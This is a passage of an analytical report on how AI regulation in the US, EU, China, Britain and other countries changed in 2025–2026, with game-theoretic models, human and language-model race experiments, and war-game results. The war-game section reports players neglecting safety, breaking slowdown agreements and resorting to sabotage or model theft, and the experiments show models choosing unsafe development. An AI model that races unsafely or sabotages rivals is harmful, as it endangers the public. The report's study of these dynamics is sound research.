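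### What Washington did

The White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025), which Trump signed on 23 January, ordered a review of Biden's measures. It also gave presidential advisers 180 days to write an action plan and the budget office 60 days to revise two memoranda on how federal agencies use and buy AI.

Vice President Vance argued for deregulation at an AI summit in Paris on 11 February. He advised other countries that it was in their own interest, saying that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry" (The Hill, *Vance rips 'excessive' AI regulation at Paris summit*, 2025). He also complained that foreign governments were harming American technology companies by "tightening the screws" on them (Madhani and Adamson, *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit*, 2025). More than 60 countries signed a joint statement at the summit.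 The United States did not sign (Associated Press, 2025), and neither did Britain.

The action plan followed on 23 July. Skadden's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025) describes it as a mix of deregulation, faster building permits, government purchasing and export controls. Much of the plan was therefore industrial policy and did not affect safety rules.

By then the federal government had few binding AI rules left to repeal, and Republicans had turned to state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike from a budget bill a provision that would have blocked states from regulating AI for up to ten years. Republicans tried again that November, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. Trump then acted without Congress. His executive order of 11 December, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*,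 created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and instructed the commerce secretary to list "onerous" laws and deny some federal broadband money to the states that had them. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the order's effect depended on court rulings and on how much the states wanted the money.

A federal law that overrides state laws does not necessarily loosen the rules. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft bill from June 2026 that would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years. It would also have required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for violating its safety requirements. The draft would have meant stricter rules for developers not covered by the existing frontier-model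 laws in California, New York and Illinois.

The states may have tightened their rules because Washington loosened its own. California's governor vetoed a safety bill for frontier models in September 2024, when Biden's order was in force, and signed a narrower one a year later, after Trump had revoked the order. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball describes state legislatures as stepping into a "federal void". If the states did respond this way, the rules American developers faced loosened less than federal policy did.

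### Washington changes direction

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order asking developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to their most capable models before release. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) describes the order as a sharp break with earlier policy. But *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (Tech Times, 2026) reports that participation is voluntary and that the government gained no power to approve or block a release.

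In *美发布新版人工智能行政令* ("US issues new AI executive order"), an article in China's military press, Wang (2026) reports that an early version of the order allowed 90 days and that some in the industry had pushed for 14. Wang sees the order as a compromise between a political promise to deregulate and the need for security, and expects that a voluntary standard could become mandatory. If officials in Beijing read the order the same way, they would not have treated American policy in mid-2026 as simple deregulation.

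On 29 September the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president and Elon Musk of xAI signed an accord with Trump. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies promised stronger internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee at each company to review the results, and that they were already doing some of this or had promised it before. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball found no mechanism to enforce it. The same companies face fines of up to 3% of their global turnover if they break EU rules (Euronews, *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves*, 2026). The accord raised American strictness only to the extent that it makes companies do more than they would have done anyway.

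That day Trump also explained why he had not wanted to cooperate much with China: "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading." His conclusion was the opposite of that in the race models, where a long lead gives a country room for more precautions.

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. This upset Republican plans to override state AI laws, according to *Democrats win Congress* (Rijo, 2026). Bracy (2026), in *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny*, sees a swing from "a brief era of tech deregulation" towards more oversight. New laws are less certain because they would have to survive a presidential veto (Londono, 2026, *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*). *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (WilmerHale, 2026) counts 256 Democratic seats in the House and 55 in the Senate, with a few races undecided. Overriding a veto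 takes two thirds of the votes in each chamber, so if every member voted, Democrats would need about 34 Republicans in the House and 12 in the Senate. They can hold hearings and issue subpoenas without Republican votes, and WilmerHale expects them to examine how companies test their models before release.

### What the EU delayed and what it kept

For most of 2025 the EU stuck to its plans for regulating AI. In early July a group of large European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, had also called for a pause (Schneier on Security, *How AI Could Drive the 2026 Midterm Elections*, 2025). The European Commission publicly ruled out a pause. On 2 August, ten days after the American action plan, the Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models took effect on schedule.

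The Commission changed its position within four months. On 19 November it proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, reached a deal on the AI part on 7 May 2026. Shumaker's *EU AI Act* (2026) dates the final votes to 16 June for Parliament and 29 June for the Council.

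| Part of the AI Act | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| **High-risk systems used on their own, such as hiring software** | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| **High-risk systems inside products, such as medical devices** | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| **National "sandboxes" for supervised testing** | August 2026 | August 2027 |
| **Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on sale** | August 2026 | December 2026 |
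| **Enforcement of duties on general-purpose models** | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| **Ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent** | None | December 2026 |

The Commission had wanted the high-risk rules to start once technical standards were ready, and no later than the dates in the table. Parliament and the Council made those dates the fixed start dates instead. Companies can now plan with more confidence, but the rules could take effect before the standards are ready.

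Under the amendments, the AI Act also no longer applies directly to machinery, according to EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a press release on the Council's vote. In exchange, the Commission can add AI safety requirements to the separate law on machines, so whether the rules become looser depends on the requirements it adds.

EEAS presents the grace period for marking AI-generated content as shorter, which is true compared with the Commission's proposal, but the original Act gave none, so the new rule is looser than the original. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains that the extra time is only for systems on the market before 2 August 2026, and that newer ones must comply from that date.

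The ban on sexual deepfakes, which also covers child sexual abuse material, clearly tightens the rules. CoinGeek's *EU lawmakers agree provisional deal on simplified AI rules* links the ban to the misuse of Grok, xAI's chatbot, to make explicit images of children and celebrities. The EU therefore loosened one part of its AI law, tightened another and left the duties on the most powerful models in place. ComplexDiscovery confirms that the Omnibus did not delay the enforcement role of the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises those models.

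### China, Britain, South Korea, Japan and Canada

China began to regulate AI early and kept adding rules. Companies have had to register recommendation algorithms with the government since 2022, and rules on deepfakes and generative AI followed in 2023. A requirement to label AI-generated content took effect on 1 September 2025. An amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, calls for monitoring of AI risks and stronger safety supervision.

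China has moved more slowly on a general AI law. Its cabinet listed one in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, then left it out in 2025. On 3 November 2026, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system (*China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*, from the news site ifeng, November 2026). A plan is weaker evidence of strictness than a rule in force, and China has postponed this law before.

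By the end of 2026, Britain had still not published its bill on the most powerful AI models. The Guardian reported in February 2025, citing Labour sources, that ministers were holding it back to align with the Trump administration. That month, three days after Vance's speech, the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Prime Minister Andy Burnham now wants international principles to come before a British bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026). Parliament did tighten the law on a narrower problem in June 2025, when the Data (Use and Access) Act made it a crime to create sexual deepfakes of adults without their consent.

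South Korea's National Assembly passed a general AI law in December 2024, a few weeks before Trump took office, and it came into force on schedule on 22 January 2026. The law requires labels on AI-generated content, risk management for "high-impact" uses such as medical care, and safety measures for the largest models. But the government promised not to fine anyone for at least a year, and the maximum fine is only 30 million won, or about $20,000.

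Japan passed its first general AI law on 28 May 2025. It lets the government investigate harmful uses of AI and advise the companies responsible, but sets no fines. Its main purpose is to promote AI, so it made Japan's loose rules only slightly stricter.

Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act would have imposed duties on high-impact systems. The bill died on 6 January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and suspended Parliament. Evan Solomon, who became Canada's first AI minister that May, said the country would stop "over-indexing on warnings and regulation" and did not plan to reintroduce the bill in full.

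Britain and Canada show why deregulation is hard to measure. Neither repealed a rule, so their existing laws did not become looser, but both ended up with looser rules than their governments had planned. Counting only repeals would miss this, but counting every abandoned bill would find deregulation almost everywhere, because most governments promise more laws than they pass.

### Replying to Washington or to something else?

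As with tax cuts, a country that loosens its AI rules after the United States does may be responding to the American change, or both countries may be responding to something else. The table lists six explanations for looser rules and the pattern each would produce.

| Explanation | Expected pattern |
|---|---|
| **Competition with looser American rules** | Governments loosen after January 2025, above all the rules that slow leading developers |
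| **American trade pressure** | Changes come soon after threats and help American companies |
| **Domestic lobbying** | Changes match what local companies asked for |
| **Late technical standards** | Only the rules that need standards slip |
| **Weak growth** | The effort starts before 2025 and covers many industries |
| **A shock from new AI models** | Many countries, including the United States, change the same kind of rule at about the same time |

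The first two are both responses to Washington. In the first, a government loosens its rules because its developers would otherwise fall behind or leave. In the second, it loosens them to avoid tariffs and could do so even if it had no AI industry. The reaction slope in the earlier models describes only the first.

The timing suggests that the EU's change did not originate in Washington. EEAS traces the simplification effort to October 2024, before Trump won the election, when European leaders asked for action on two reports about the EU's economy, by Enrico Letta and Mario Draghi. Canada's bill also died two weeks before he took office, and South Korea had already passed its law. Britain's case is less clear, because ministers had hoped to publish their bill before Christmas 2024, so it was already late when American policy changed.

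But the timing doesn't rule out a later American influence. In October 2024 European leaders were asking for less bureaucracy in general, and in July 2025 the Commission still refused to pause the AI Act. It changed its mind between then and November. By that time it was clear that European standards bodies would miss the deadline for the high-risk rules. The EU and the United States had also published a joint trade statement in August that promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers".

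The timing of events can also be misleading about why a government acted. On 11 February 2025, the day of Vance's speech, the Commission adopted a work programme that included plans to drop a proposed law on liability for harm from AI. Officials must have drafted the programme before they heard the speech, even though the shared date makes the decision look like a reply. China's DeepSeek released its reasoning model on 20 January 2025, the day Trump revoked Biden's order. A government that relaxed its plans that spring because it feared falling behind could have been responding to either event.

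*Officials' stated reasons* are mostly about growth. Marilena Raouna, a Cypriot minister speaking for the Council in June 2026, said the amendments would make the EU more competitive and give companies more legal certainty. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told the Financial Times in February 2025 that the EU was not cutting technology rules because of pressure from Trump or American companies. Such denials are weak evidence, because governments don't like to admit giving in. In November 2025 the same newspaper quoted an EU official as saying that Brussels had been "engaging" with the Trump administration about changes to the AI Act.

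Even the word "competitive" is ambiguous. Draghi's report is largely about Europe's failure to keep up with American innovation, so the worry behind the Omnibus comes partly from the United States. But Draghi was worried about American productivity and investment. He could not have been responding to American deregulation, because he published the report in September 2024, when Biden's safety order was still in force.

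*The choice of rules* to postpone is more informative. The EU postponed the high-risk rules, which mainly affect companies that use AI in hiring, credit or medical devices, and left the duties on general-purpose models alone. A government worried about the AI race, or about pleasing Washington, would start with those duties, because they affect the leading developers, most of which are American. The high-risk rules also depended on the missing standards, so late standards explain the EU's choice better than worry about the race or a wish to please Washington. They don't explain everything, because the Omnibus also exempted machinery and left some duties lighter even after the standards arrive.

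Lobbying also suggests that the EU's delay of its AI rules had causes other than American deregulation. The companies that wrote to the Commission in July 2025 wanted to delay both the high-risk rules and those for general-purpose models, and they got about half of what they asked for. *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (Stan, 2026) describes businesses as having demanded the whole simplification drive, then complaining that it was too slow. The drive has produced about a dozen packages since February 2025, covering industries from chemicals to agriculture. American AI policy can't explain why the EU simplified its farming rules. Since other industries got relief too, much of the AI delay would probably have happened without Trump's order.

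*Countries outside the competition* could provide a second comparison. If they loosened their AI rules as much as the EU did, a common cause would be likely. But Kazakhstan and Vietnam, which have no realistic chance of leading in AI, both passed their first general AI laws at the end of 2025, so the loosening was not worldwide. The comparison is limited because these countries had almost no AI rules to loosen. A good test would need a country with strict rules already in force, little trade with the United States and no ambition to host leading developers, and there isn't an obvious one.

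American trade pressure leaves clearer evidence when it works. In February 2025 Trump threatened tariffs against countries that taxed or regulated American technology companies in ways he considered unfair. On 27 June he broke off trade talks with Canada over its digital services tax. Two days later Canada announced the tax's repeal, saying it wanted to restart the talks. Nothing comparable happened in the history of the AI Act. But pressure can also work quietly and slowly, and the EU had more at stake in its trade relations with Washington than a single tax.

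Britain's delay of its AI bill is the most likely example of a government responding to US deregulation. The bill targeted a handful of developers, nearly all of them American, and did not have to wait for others to write technical standards. Ministers reportedly delayed it to align with the Trump administration, but it is unclear from the reporting whether they feared losing investment or wanted good relations. They also faced a domestic dispute over whether AI companies could train their models on copyrighted work.

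### The shock of 2026

Some of the tightening in 2026 seems to have been a response to new AI models more than to other governments. In September 2026, Republican senators Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating an AI safety bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, as LaCasse recounts in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. A year earlier, Cruz had warned against burdening developers with European-style rules. He changed his position after a series of cyberattacks by AI systems and the resignation of an Anthropic researcher, which people who knew of the negotiations described to the news site Semafor as the bill's main motive.

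A shared shock can also involve different products in different countries. The EU banned AI tools for sexual deepfakes after the misuse of Grok, while Trump's June 2026 order focused on models that can find weaknesses in computer systems. China announced its plan for faster legislation on the day of the American midterms, so it can't have been responding to the Democrats' victory, but it could have been responding to the same cyberattacks that alarmed Congress. Each government was mostly reacting to what AI systems had done, although the dates alone might suggest that strictness had begun to spread from country to country.

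The direction of China's reaction slope is hard to determine. China tightened its AI rules in 2025 while the United States was loosening its own, which suggests a negative slope. But China's regulator had already published a draft of the labelling rules in September 2024, and the country has added AI rules in most years since 2022, regardless of US policy. The simplest reading is that the slope is close to zero and that domestic aims, including political control of content, determine how strict China's rules are.

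### Loosening, holding and tightening

| AI power | Direction from 2025 to 2026 | Confidence in the direction | Was it a reply to Washington? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EU** | Loosened high-risk rules, held on general-purpose models, tightened on sexual deepfakes | High | Perhaps in small part |
| **Britain** | Held, but put off a planned tightening; tightened on sexual deepfakes | High | Probably in part |
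| **China** | Tightened | High for rules in force, low for the planned law | Probably not |
| **South Korea** | Tightened its law, but suspended fines | High | Not the law; perhaps the suspension |
| **Japan** | Tightened slightly | Medium | Probably not |
| **Canada** | Held, after a planned tightening lapsed | Medium | Not at first; perhaps later |

Only the EU loosened rules it had already adopted, and it did so mostly for European reasons. On this evidence, American deregulation did not set off worldwide deregulation. The fear that it would was reasonable in early 2025, and Britain's delay shows that the fear had some basis.

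The result also doesn't prove that countries ignore each other's rules. If there were seven equally important AI powers with a reaction slope of 0.7, the estimate for corporate tax, and one cut its strictness by 0.1, each of the others would first loosen by only about 0.012, and by about 0.035 after all the countries had responded to one another. A cut of 0.1 may overstate the American change, since Biden's order mainly required developers to report test results. Laws change in much larger steps than 0.035, so a change that small would more likely appear in how often inspectors visit or how quickly ministers write guidance, which few outsiders can observe.

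## How do people and analysts handle chains of reaction in practice?

The models discussed so far assume that every government can work out its best response. Two years of AI policy is too short a period, and too much else happened during it, to show whether governments reason this way. Experiments can at least show what people do when a researcher sets the payoffs and records every move.

### An AI race between volunteers

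In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired volunteers online and asked each to run a company in a technological race. In every round, both players chose at the same time between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe development also paid more in each round, whatever the rival did. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won a £2 bonus.

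Only the winner, or both players if they tied, risked losing everything they had earned in the race. A winner who had always chosen unsafe development faced the maximum risk, which was 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. One who had chosen it half the time faced half that risk.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions in advance. They expected people to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and expected people's taste for gambling to predict how they played. The results supported neither. Among the 338 people in the main analysis, about 56% of choices after the first round were unsafe at each level of risk. In the group with a maximum risk of 10%, which the researchers added later, the figure was 64%.

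Players who had worked out the best strategy would have reacted much more strongly. Fernández Domingos and Han also built a model in which the strategies that earn the most spread through a population. With little randomness, the model predicts that players will almost always play unsafely at a maximum risk of 60% and almost never at 90%.

The rival's last move predicted people's choices better. In the fullest version of the main analysis, its coefficient is 0.607 for players who had just played safe themselves, so their odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high after the rival had played unsafe as after the rival had played safe. If such a player would choose unsafe development 50% of the time after a safe move by the rival, an unsafe move would raise that to about 65%. In the terms used for governments, this is a positive reaction slope of roughly 0.15, far below the slope of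 1 that would mean matching the rival one for one.

Even that may be too high. The researchers looked for this pattern only after their predictions had failed. The type of analysis they had registered in advance allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout. It gives a coefficient of only 0.28, which corresponds to odds about 1.3 times as high, and the result narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Neither analysis can show that the rival's move caused the reply, because each choice also depends on everything that happened earlier in the race.

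The evidence on the effect of falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players played safe, each step of lead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of an unsafe choice. But the same coefficients imply that a lead made almost no difference when only the rival had just played unsafe, and that it went with slightly higher odds of another unsafe choice when the player had.

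Unlike these volunteers, a government has advisers and months to think, and it is deciding about dangers that also fall on other countries. The experiment left out shared risk entirely. Still, people adjusted little to a large change in the danger and apparently more to a visible move by a rival. If ministers are similar, a well-publicised repeal could provoke more imitation than its real effect on competition would justify, and a quiet failure to enforce the same rule could provoke less.

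### Language models in the same race

Language models are a cheap substitute for volunteers, and an analyst could use them to play governments. To test how closely such players resemble people, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) gave the same race to seven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in *Humans Are More Diverse*. Each model played against a copy of itself. A statistical model then used five pieces of information to predict a player's next choice, and the last column of the table shows how much it relied on one of them, the rival's last move.

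| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds | Weight of the rival's last move |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5-nano** | 17% | 4% |
| **Claude Sonnet 5** | 22% | 51% |
| **Claude Opus 5** | 33% | 43% |
| **GPT-5.4-nano** | 54% | 7% |
| **People** | 56% | 48% |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 73% | 15% |
| **Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite** | 83% | 7% |

GPT-5.4-nano played unsafe almost exactly as often as people did, but its choices depended little on what its rival did. An analyst who checked only the average would have thought it imitated people well. The 43% for Claude Opus 5 is also misleading, because that model played unsafe almost every time when the risk was low and almost never when it was high. Both copies therefore did the same thing, and each seemed to be following the other.

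People also varied much more than Claude Opus 5. Pham and colleagues sorted the opening rounds of all the races into eleven patterns of play and found all eleven among the human players, but only two in Claude Opus 5's races. Sixty runs of one model may therefore be closer to one answer repeated than to sixty independent answers, and an analyst who treats them as a sample of possible governments will underestimate the uncertainty.

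Instructions about character are a bigger problem for anyone who wants to simulate a particular government. Pham and colleagues told models to adopt one of six levels of risk tolerance. Going from the lowest level to the highest raised the share of unsafe choices by between 50 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, measured risk tolerance made almost no difference. If an analyst tells a model to play a cautious Japan or a reckless America, the result will mostly reflect the word "cautious" or "reckless".

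A model may also play without following the game. Pham and colleagues examined this in one small model, Qwen2.5-7B. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. Telling the race as a different story changed its choices when one of two arbitrary letters stood for safe development, but not when the other did. Larger models may do better, but Pham and colleagues didn't give the other models in their study the same test.

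The study also tested two small OpenAI models in races with three, four and five players. GPT-5-nano played unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%. The payoffs in each round changed along with the number of players, so these figures neither support nor refute the theory that more contenders make a race more dangerous. For now, language models seem more useful for suggesting moves that an analyst has overlooked than for estimating how likely a government is to make them.

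### Thinking one to three steps ahead

Even people who understand a game well usually follow the chain of replies for only a few steps. Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, studied this with a contest in which everyone picks a number from 0 to 100 and the winner is whoever comes closest to a set fraction of the average, such as two thirds.

A player who expects the others to choose at random, with an average of 50, picks 33. One who expects everyone else to reason that way picks 22, and a third step leads to 15. The only equilibrium is for everybody to choose 0, because at any higher average each player would want to choose a number below it. Few people choose 0 when they first play. Most stop after one to three steps, and economists call a player who takes *k* steps a *level-k* thinker.

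To win, a player has to judge how many steps ahead the others will reason. Suppose that three of a player's nine opponents choose 33, four choose 22 and two choose 15. If the player chooses 16, the average is 23.3 and two thirds of it is about 15.5, so 16 wins. A player who reasoned all the way to the equilibrium of 0 would do worse than everyone who chose 15 or 22.

Costa-Gomes and Crawford (2006), in *Cognition and Behavior in Two-Person Guessing Games*, recorded people's first responses to 16 related games. Most players understood the games, but many had too simple an idea of how the other player would decide. Governments can easily make the same mistake. A ministry may know its own options in detail and still assume that every other country will keep its current rules.

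Deregulation can spread in the same way as low guesses, because lower choices by others make a lower choice more attractive. In the earlier example of three countries with a reaction slope of 1.5, a drop in strictness from 0.6 to 0.55 ends with no rules anywhere. Even a government that foresees this would do worse by abolishing its rules at once if the other two think only one step ahead. Those two will go to 0.525, and the best reply to that is about 0.49. Going straight to zero would lower the government's payoff by about 0.12 and bring the others down faster.

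So the equilibrium can predict where a slide ends even when it predicts the next move poorly. If rivals look only a step or two ahead, there may be time to stop the slide before it goes far. When reactions are weak, it hardly matters how many steps ahead countries think. In the first three-country example, with a slope of 0.5, country B would cut its strictness to 0.5 if it thought one step ahead and to 0.475 if it thought two.

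### Working through a case

Analysts can rarely calculate the equilibrium of a real dispute. They can, however, draw a short decision tree, estimate how each country will react, follow the reactions for a few rounds and check how much the answer depends on guesses. Suppose, for example, that Britain, a mid-sized power, had passed its AI bill before the United States loosened its rules. The numbers below are invented.

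In RAND's model both countries choose at the same time, but Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that real governments may move in turn. A *decision tree* shows the order of moves and the options at each one. Britain first decides whether to keep its rules or match the American ones. If it keeps them, the United States can accept this or threaten tariffs. If the United States threatens tariffs, Britain can give in or refuse.

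| Course of events | Britain's payoff | American payoff |
|---|---|---|
| **Britain matches at once** | 4 | 5 |
| **Britain keeps its rules and Washington accepts** | 6 | 3 |
| **Washington threatens and Britain gives in** | 3 | 4 |
| **Washington threatens and Britain refuses** | 2 | 1 |

*Backward induction* solves the tree by starting with the last decision, as in the earlier game between a regulator and a company that might evade its rules. If Washington threatens, Britain gives in, because it gets 3 by giving in and 2 by refusing. Washington expects this, so it threatens, which gets it 4 instead of 3. Britain therefore does better to match at once and get 4 than to keep its rules and end up with 3.

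Suppose Britain's payoff from refusing were 3.5 instead of 2, perhaps because other countries supported it. Britain would then refuse, Washington would gain nothing by threatening, and Britain could keep its rules and get 6. A small change in one payoff at the end of the tree reverses the first decision.

Britain may also be unsure whether Washington would make a threat at all. If Britain would give in to one, keeping its rules brings 6 without a threat and 3 with one, which is better on average than matching unless the chance of a threat is above two thirds. Washington threatened Canada over its digital services tax, but it has made no clearly similar threat over the EU's AI Act. Giving up the rules in advance would therefore make sense only if Britain had a particular reason to expect a threat.

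Trees should be short, because backward induction can give absurdly confident answers about long chains. Abraham and colleagues mention the standard example, a prisoner's dilemma that two countries repeat a known number of times. Neither has a reason to be cautious in the last round, so neither has one in the round before, and so on back to the start. Both therefore accelerate in every round, even if there are a hundred. That prediction holds only if each country is certain that the other reasons through all hundred steps, and few people would reason that far.

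The next step is to judge whether each of the other countries would loosen, hold or tighten its rules. Britain's decision would probably have little effect on the United States or China, which pay more attention to each other and to politics at home. The EU kept its duties on the most powerful models after the American change, so a slope near zero is a sensible first guess for those rules. Japan might follow other countries slightly. Britain's own slope is uncertain because officials can't be sure how many companies would leave.

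Suppose Britain, Japan, the EU and the United States all start at a strictness of 0.6, and each responds to the average strictness of the other three. The United States falls to 0.3 and stays there, and the EU doesn't move. If Britain and Japan both have a slope of 0.5, each first goes to 0.55. Each then responds to the other's loosening by going to about 0.542, and in the third round to about 0.54, where the process ends.

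When the steps in a chain shrink, later rounds change the answer by less than any realistic error in the slope, so there is little point in calculating them. If the steps are growing in the second or third round, an analyst should look for a tipping point.

Because the payoffs are uncertain, the last step is to repeat the calculation with other assumptions. In the next table, the EU either stays at 0.6 or follows the United States to 0.3, and Britain and Japan have the same slope within each row. The last three columns show how much Britain loses, in thousandths of a point, compared with its best choice.

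| Case | Best strictness | Match at 0.3 | Trim to 0.54 | Hold at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU holds, slope −0.25** | 0.62 | 52 | 3 | 0 |
| **EU holds, slope 0** | 0.60 | 45 | 2 | 0 |
| **EU holds, slope 0.5** | 0.54 | 29 | 0 | 2 |
| **EU holds, slope 1** | 0.45 | 11 | 4 | 11 |
| **EU follows, slope 0.5** | 0.48 | 16 | 2 | 7 |
| **EU follows, slope 1** | 0.30 | 0 | 29 | 45 |

As long as the EU keeps its rules unchanged, Britain never does better by matching the American cut than by leaving its own rules alone. This is true even if Britain follows the average strictness of the others one for one, because that average has fallen much less than American strictness has. Matching is the best of the three policies only in the last row, where Britain is highly sensitive to competition and the EU has loosened its rules too.

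Trimming the rules slightly is close to the best choice in each of the first five rows, so it suits a government that doesn't know its slope. Holding the rules where they are is nearly as good unless the slope is steep. Before choosing, British officials would learn more by finding out what Brussels intends to do than by refining their estimate of how far Washington has gone.

This method doesn't require a probability for every case, but it can test only the cases that someone has thought of.

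### What war games add

War games can reveal moves missing from an analyst's tree. Teams play governments or companies, and a facilitator decides the results of their actions. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 runs of a game called Intelligence Rising between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours of play in total.

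Two teams play the United States and China, and two play technology companies. In each turn, which covers two years, every team secretly commits to up to two policy actions and decides how to use its AI researchers. Dice rolls determine uncertain results, including whether the most advanced AI system is safe.

Governments in the game usually reacted late, often dealing with problems caused by the last generation of AI, such as disinformation, while companies were already close to something far more powerful. Companies told governments that safety was important but neglected it as the race neared its end. In almost every run, the facilitator explicitly offered teams the option of delaying the final system because of safety concerns, and no team took it. In a few games, players agreed to slow down or develop the technology jointly, but someone often broke the agreement. The best outcomes tended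 to come from early cooperation between states or from a pause before the most advanced systems.

In quite a few games, the side that was behind launched a cyberattack or military attack to stop the leader. This is the most useful pattern for studying chains of reaction. Theft of AI models or research secrets was among the most common events. In about a third of the most recent runs, computing power was the main factor in China's actions towards Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips.

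In the simple model of strictness, a country can respond only by changing its own rules. A deregulation may look harmless in the model because no rival loosens its rules in return, yet it might still provoke sabotage or theft. An analyst should add these replies to the tree when the deregulation could bring a rival close to defeat. Sabotage or theft makes much less sense as a response to lighter labelling duties, for example.

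The game is also relevant to the British example. In early versions, the designers tried adding teams that neither had nor governed advanced AI developers. Those teams had few options and rarely changed the result. This fits the view that a mid-sized power's reply matters mainly to itself, but it happened partly because the game focuses on who builds the most powerful system. A game about selling AI products across borders would give the EU, for example, many more options.

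The 43 runs are weaker evidence about real governments than they sound. The three facilitators helped design the game, judged the players' moves and later pooled their own recollections of the runs. They filled in the documentation form for only 17 of them. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge these problems, and they mostly report patterns as "often" or "usually" rather than as counts.

Many players already worked on AI or were training to do so, and five runs took place at effective altruism conferences, where many attendees worry about AI risk. The designers also built the game around a race, partly to raise awareness of catastrophic risks. Teams could therefore be expected to race, and the fact that they did is weak evidence that governments would. The teams' refusal to delay is more informative, because it goes against what many of these players believed about safety.

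### States are not single minds

A more basic objection is that the trees, the tables and most of the theory behind them treat each government as a single player. But a government's reply comes out of disputes among ministers, legislators, officials, companies and courts, and may be one that none of them would have chosen.

In *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), the political scientist Robert Putnam offered a partial answer by describing international negotiation as a *two-level game*. A leader bargains with other governments at one level and has to win approval at home at the other. A country's *win-set* is the range of outcomes that enough people at home would accept. Two governments can agree only on an outcome in both countries' win-sets.

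The same idea can limit a country's reply to deregulation abroad. Suppose British ministers would like to go from 0.6 to 0.54, but Parliament will pass nothing below 0.58. Britain then stops at 0.58. If Parliament will pass nothing below 0.6, American deregulation has no effect on British law, whatever ministers want. The American Senate set a limit of this kind when it refused to block state AI laws.

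Narrow win-sets may be one reason why governments reacted so little to Washington in 2025 and 2026. But they don't make policy stable, because an election can move the whole range of politically acceptable policies at once. An analyst who had carefully estimated a country's reaction slope would then see a large policy change that no foreign government had caused.

Elections had a similar effect in Intelligence Rising, where Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that a change from a Democratic to a Republican president usually disrupted trust and existing agreements. Players portrayed China as steadier and its companies as loyal to the state, while American companies more often acted without their government's knowledge. But most players came from Europe and the United States, and even the American players found it hard to switch between playing a president of one party and one of the other.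 The game is therefore better evidence of what such players expect from these countries than of how the countries behave.

Domestic limits can also strengthen a government's position abroad. In the British tree, Washington threatened because it expected Britain to give in. If ministers could show that Parliament would never repeal the rules, the threat would only lead to a tariff dispute, and Washington would do better to accept the rules. Putnam made this point about negotiators in general, building on earlier work by the economist Thomas Schelling. But a government with little freedom at home is also harder to reach an agreement with, and may sincerely promise something that its legislature then rejects.

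The two-level game model still leaves a lot out. In the EU, member governments add a third level between Brussels and the voters. Large AI companies lobby in several capitals at once, so the domestic politics of different countries aren't separate. Governments also don't always need anyone's approval to deregulate. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI without a vote in Congress.

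## Can conditional promises stop or reverse the slide?

A government that loosens its AI rules this year will face the same rivals next year, and those rivals can make their restraint depend on what it does. If each country promises to stay cautious as long as the others do, caution can become the best choice even in a prisoner's dilemma. This works only if the others can detect a breach in time and the race is likely to last long enough for them to respond.

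### A race that could end in any round

In the repeated version of RAND's game, two countries choose between caution and acceleration in each round. Every round has the same chance of producing AGI, which ends the game. Abraham and colleagues study a *grim trigger* threat, under which both countries stay cautious until one accelerates, and then both accelerate for good. Neither country knows which round will be the last, so they can't reason backwards from a final round to abandon caution earlier.

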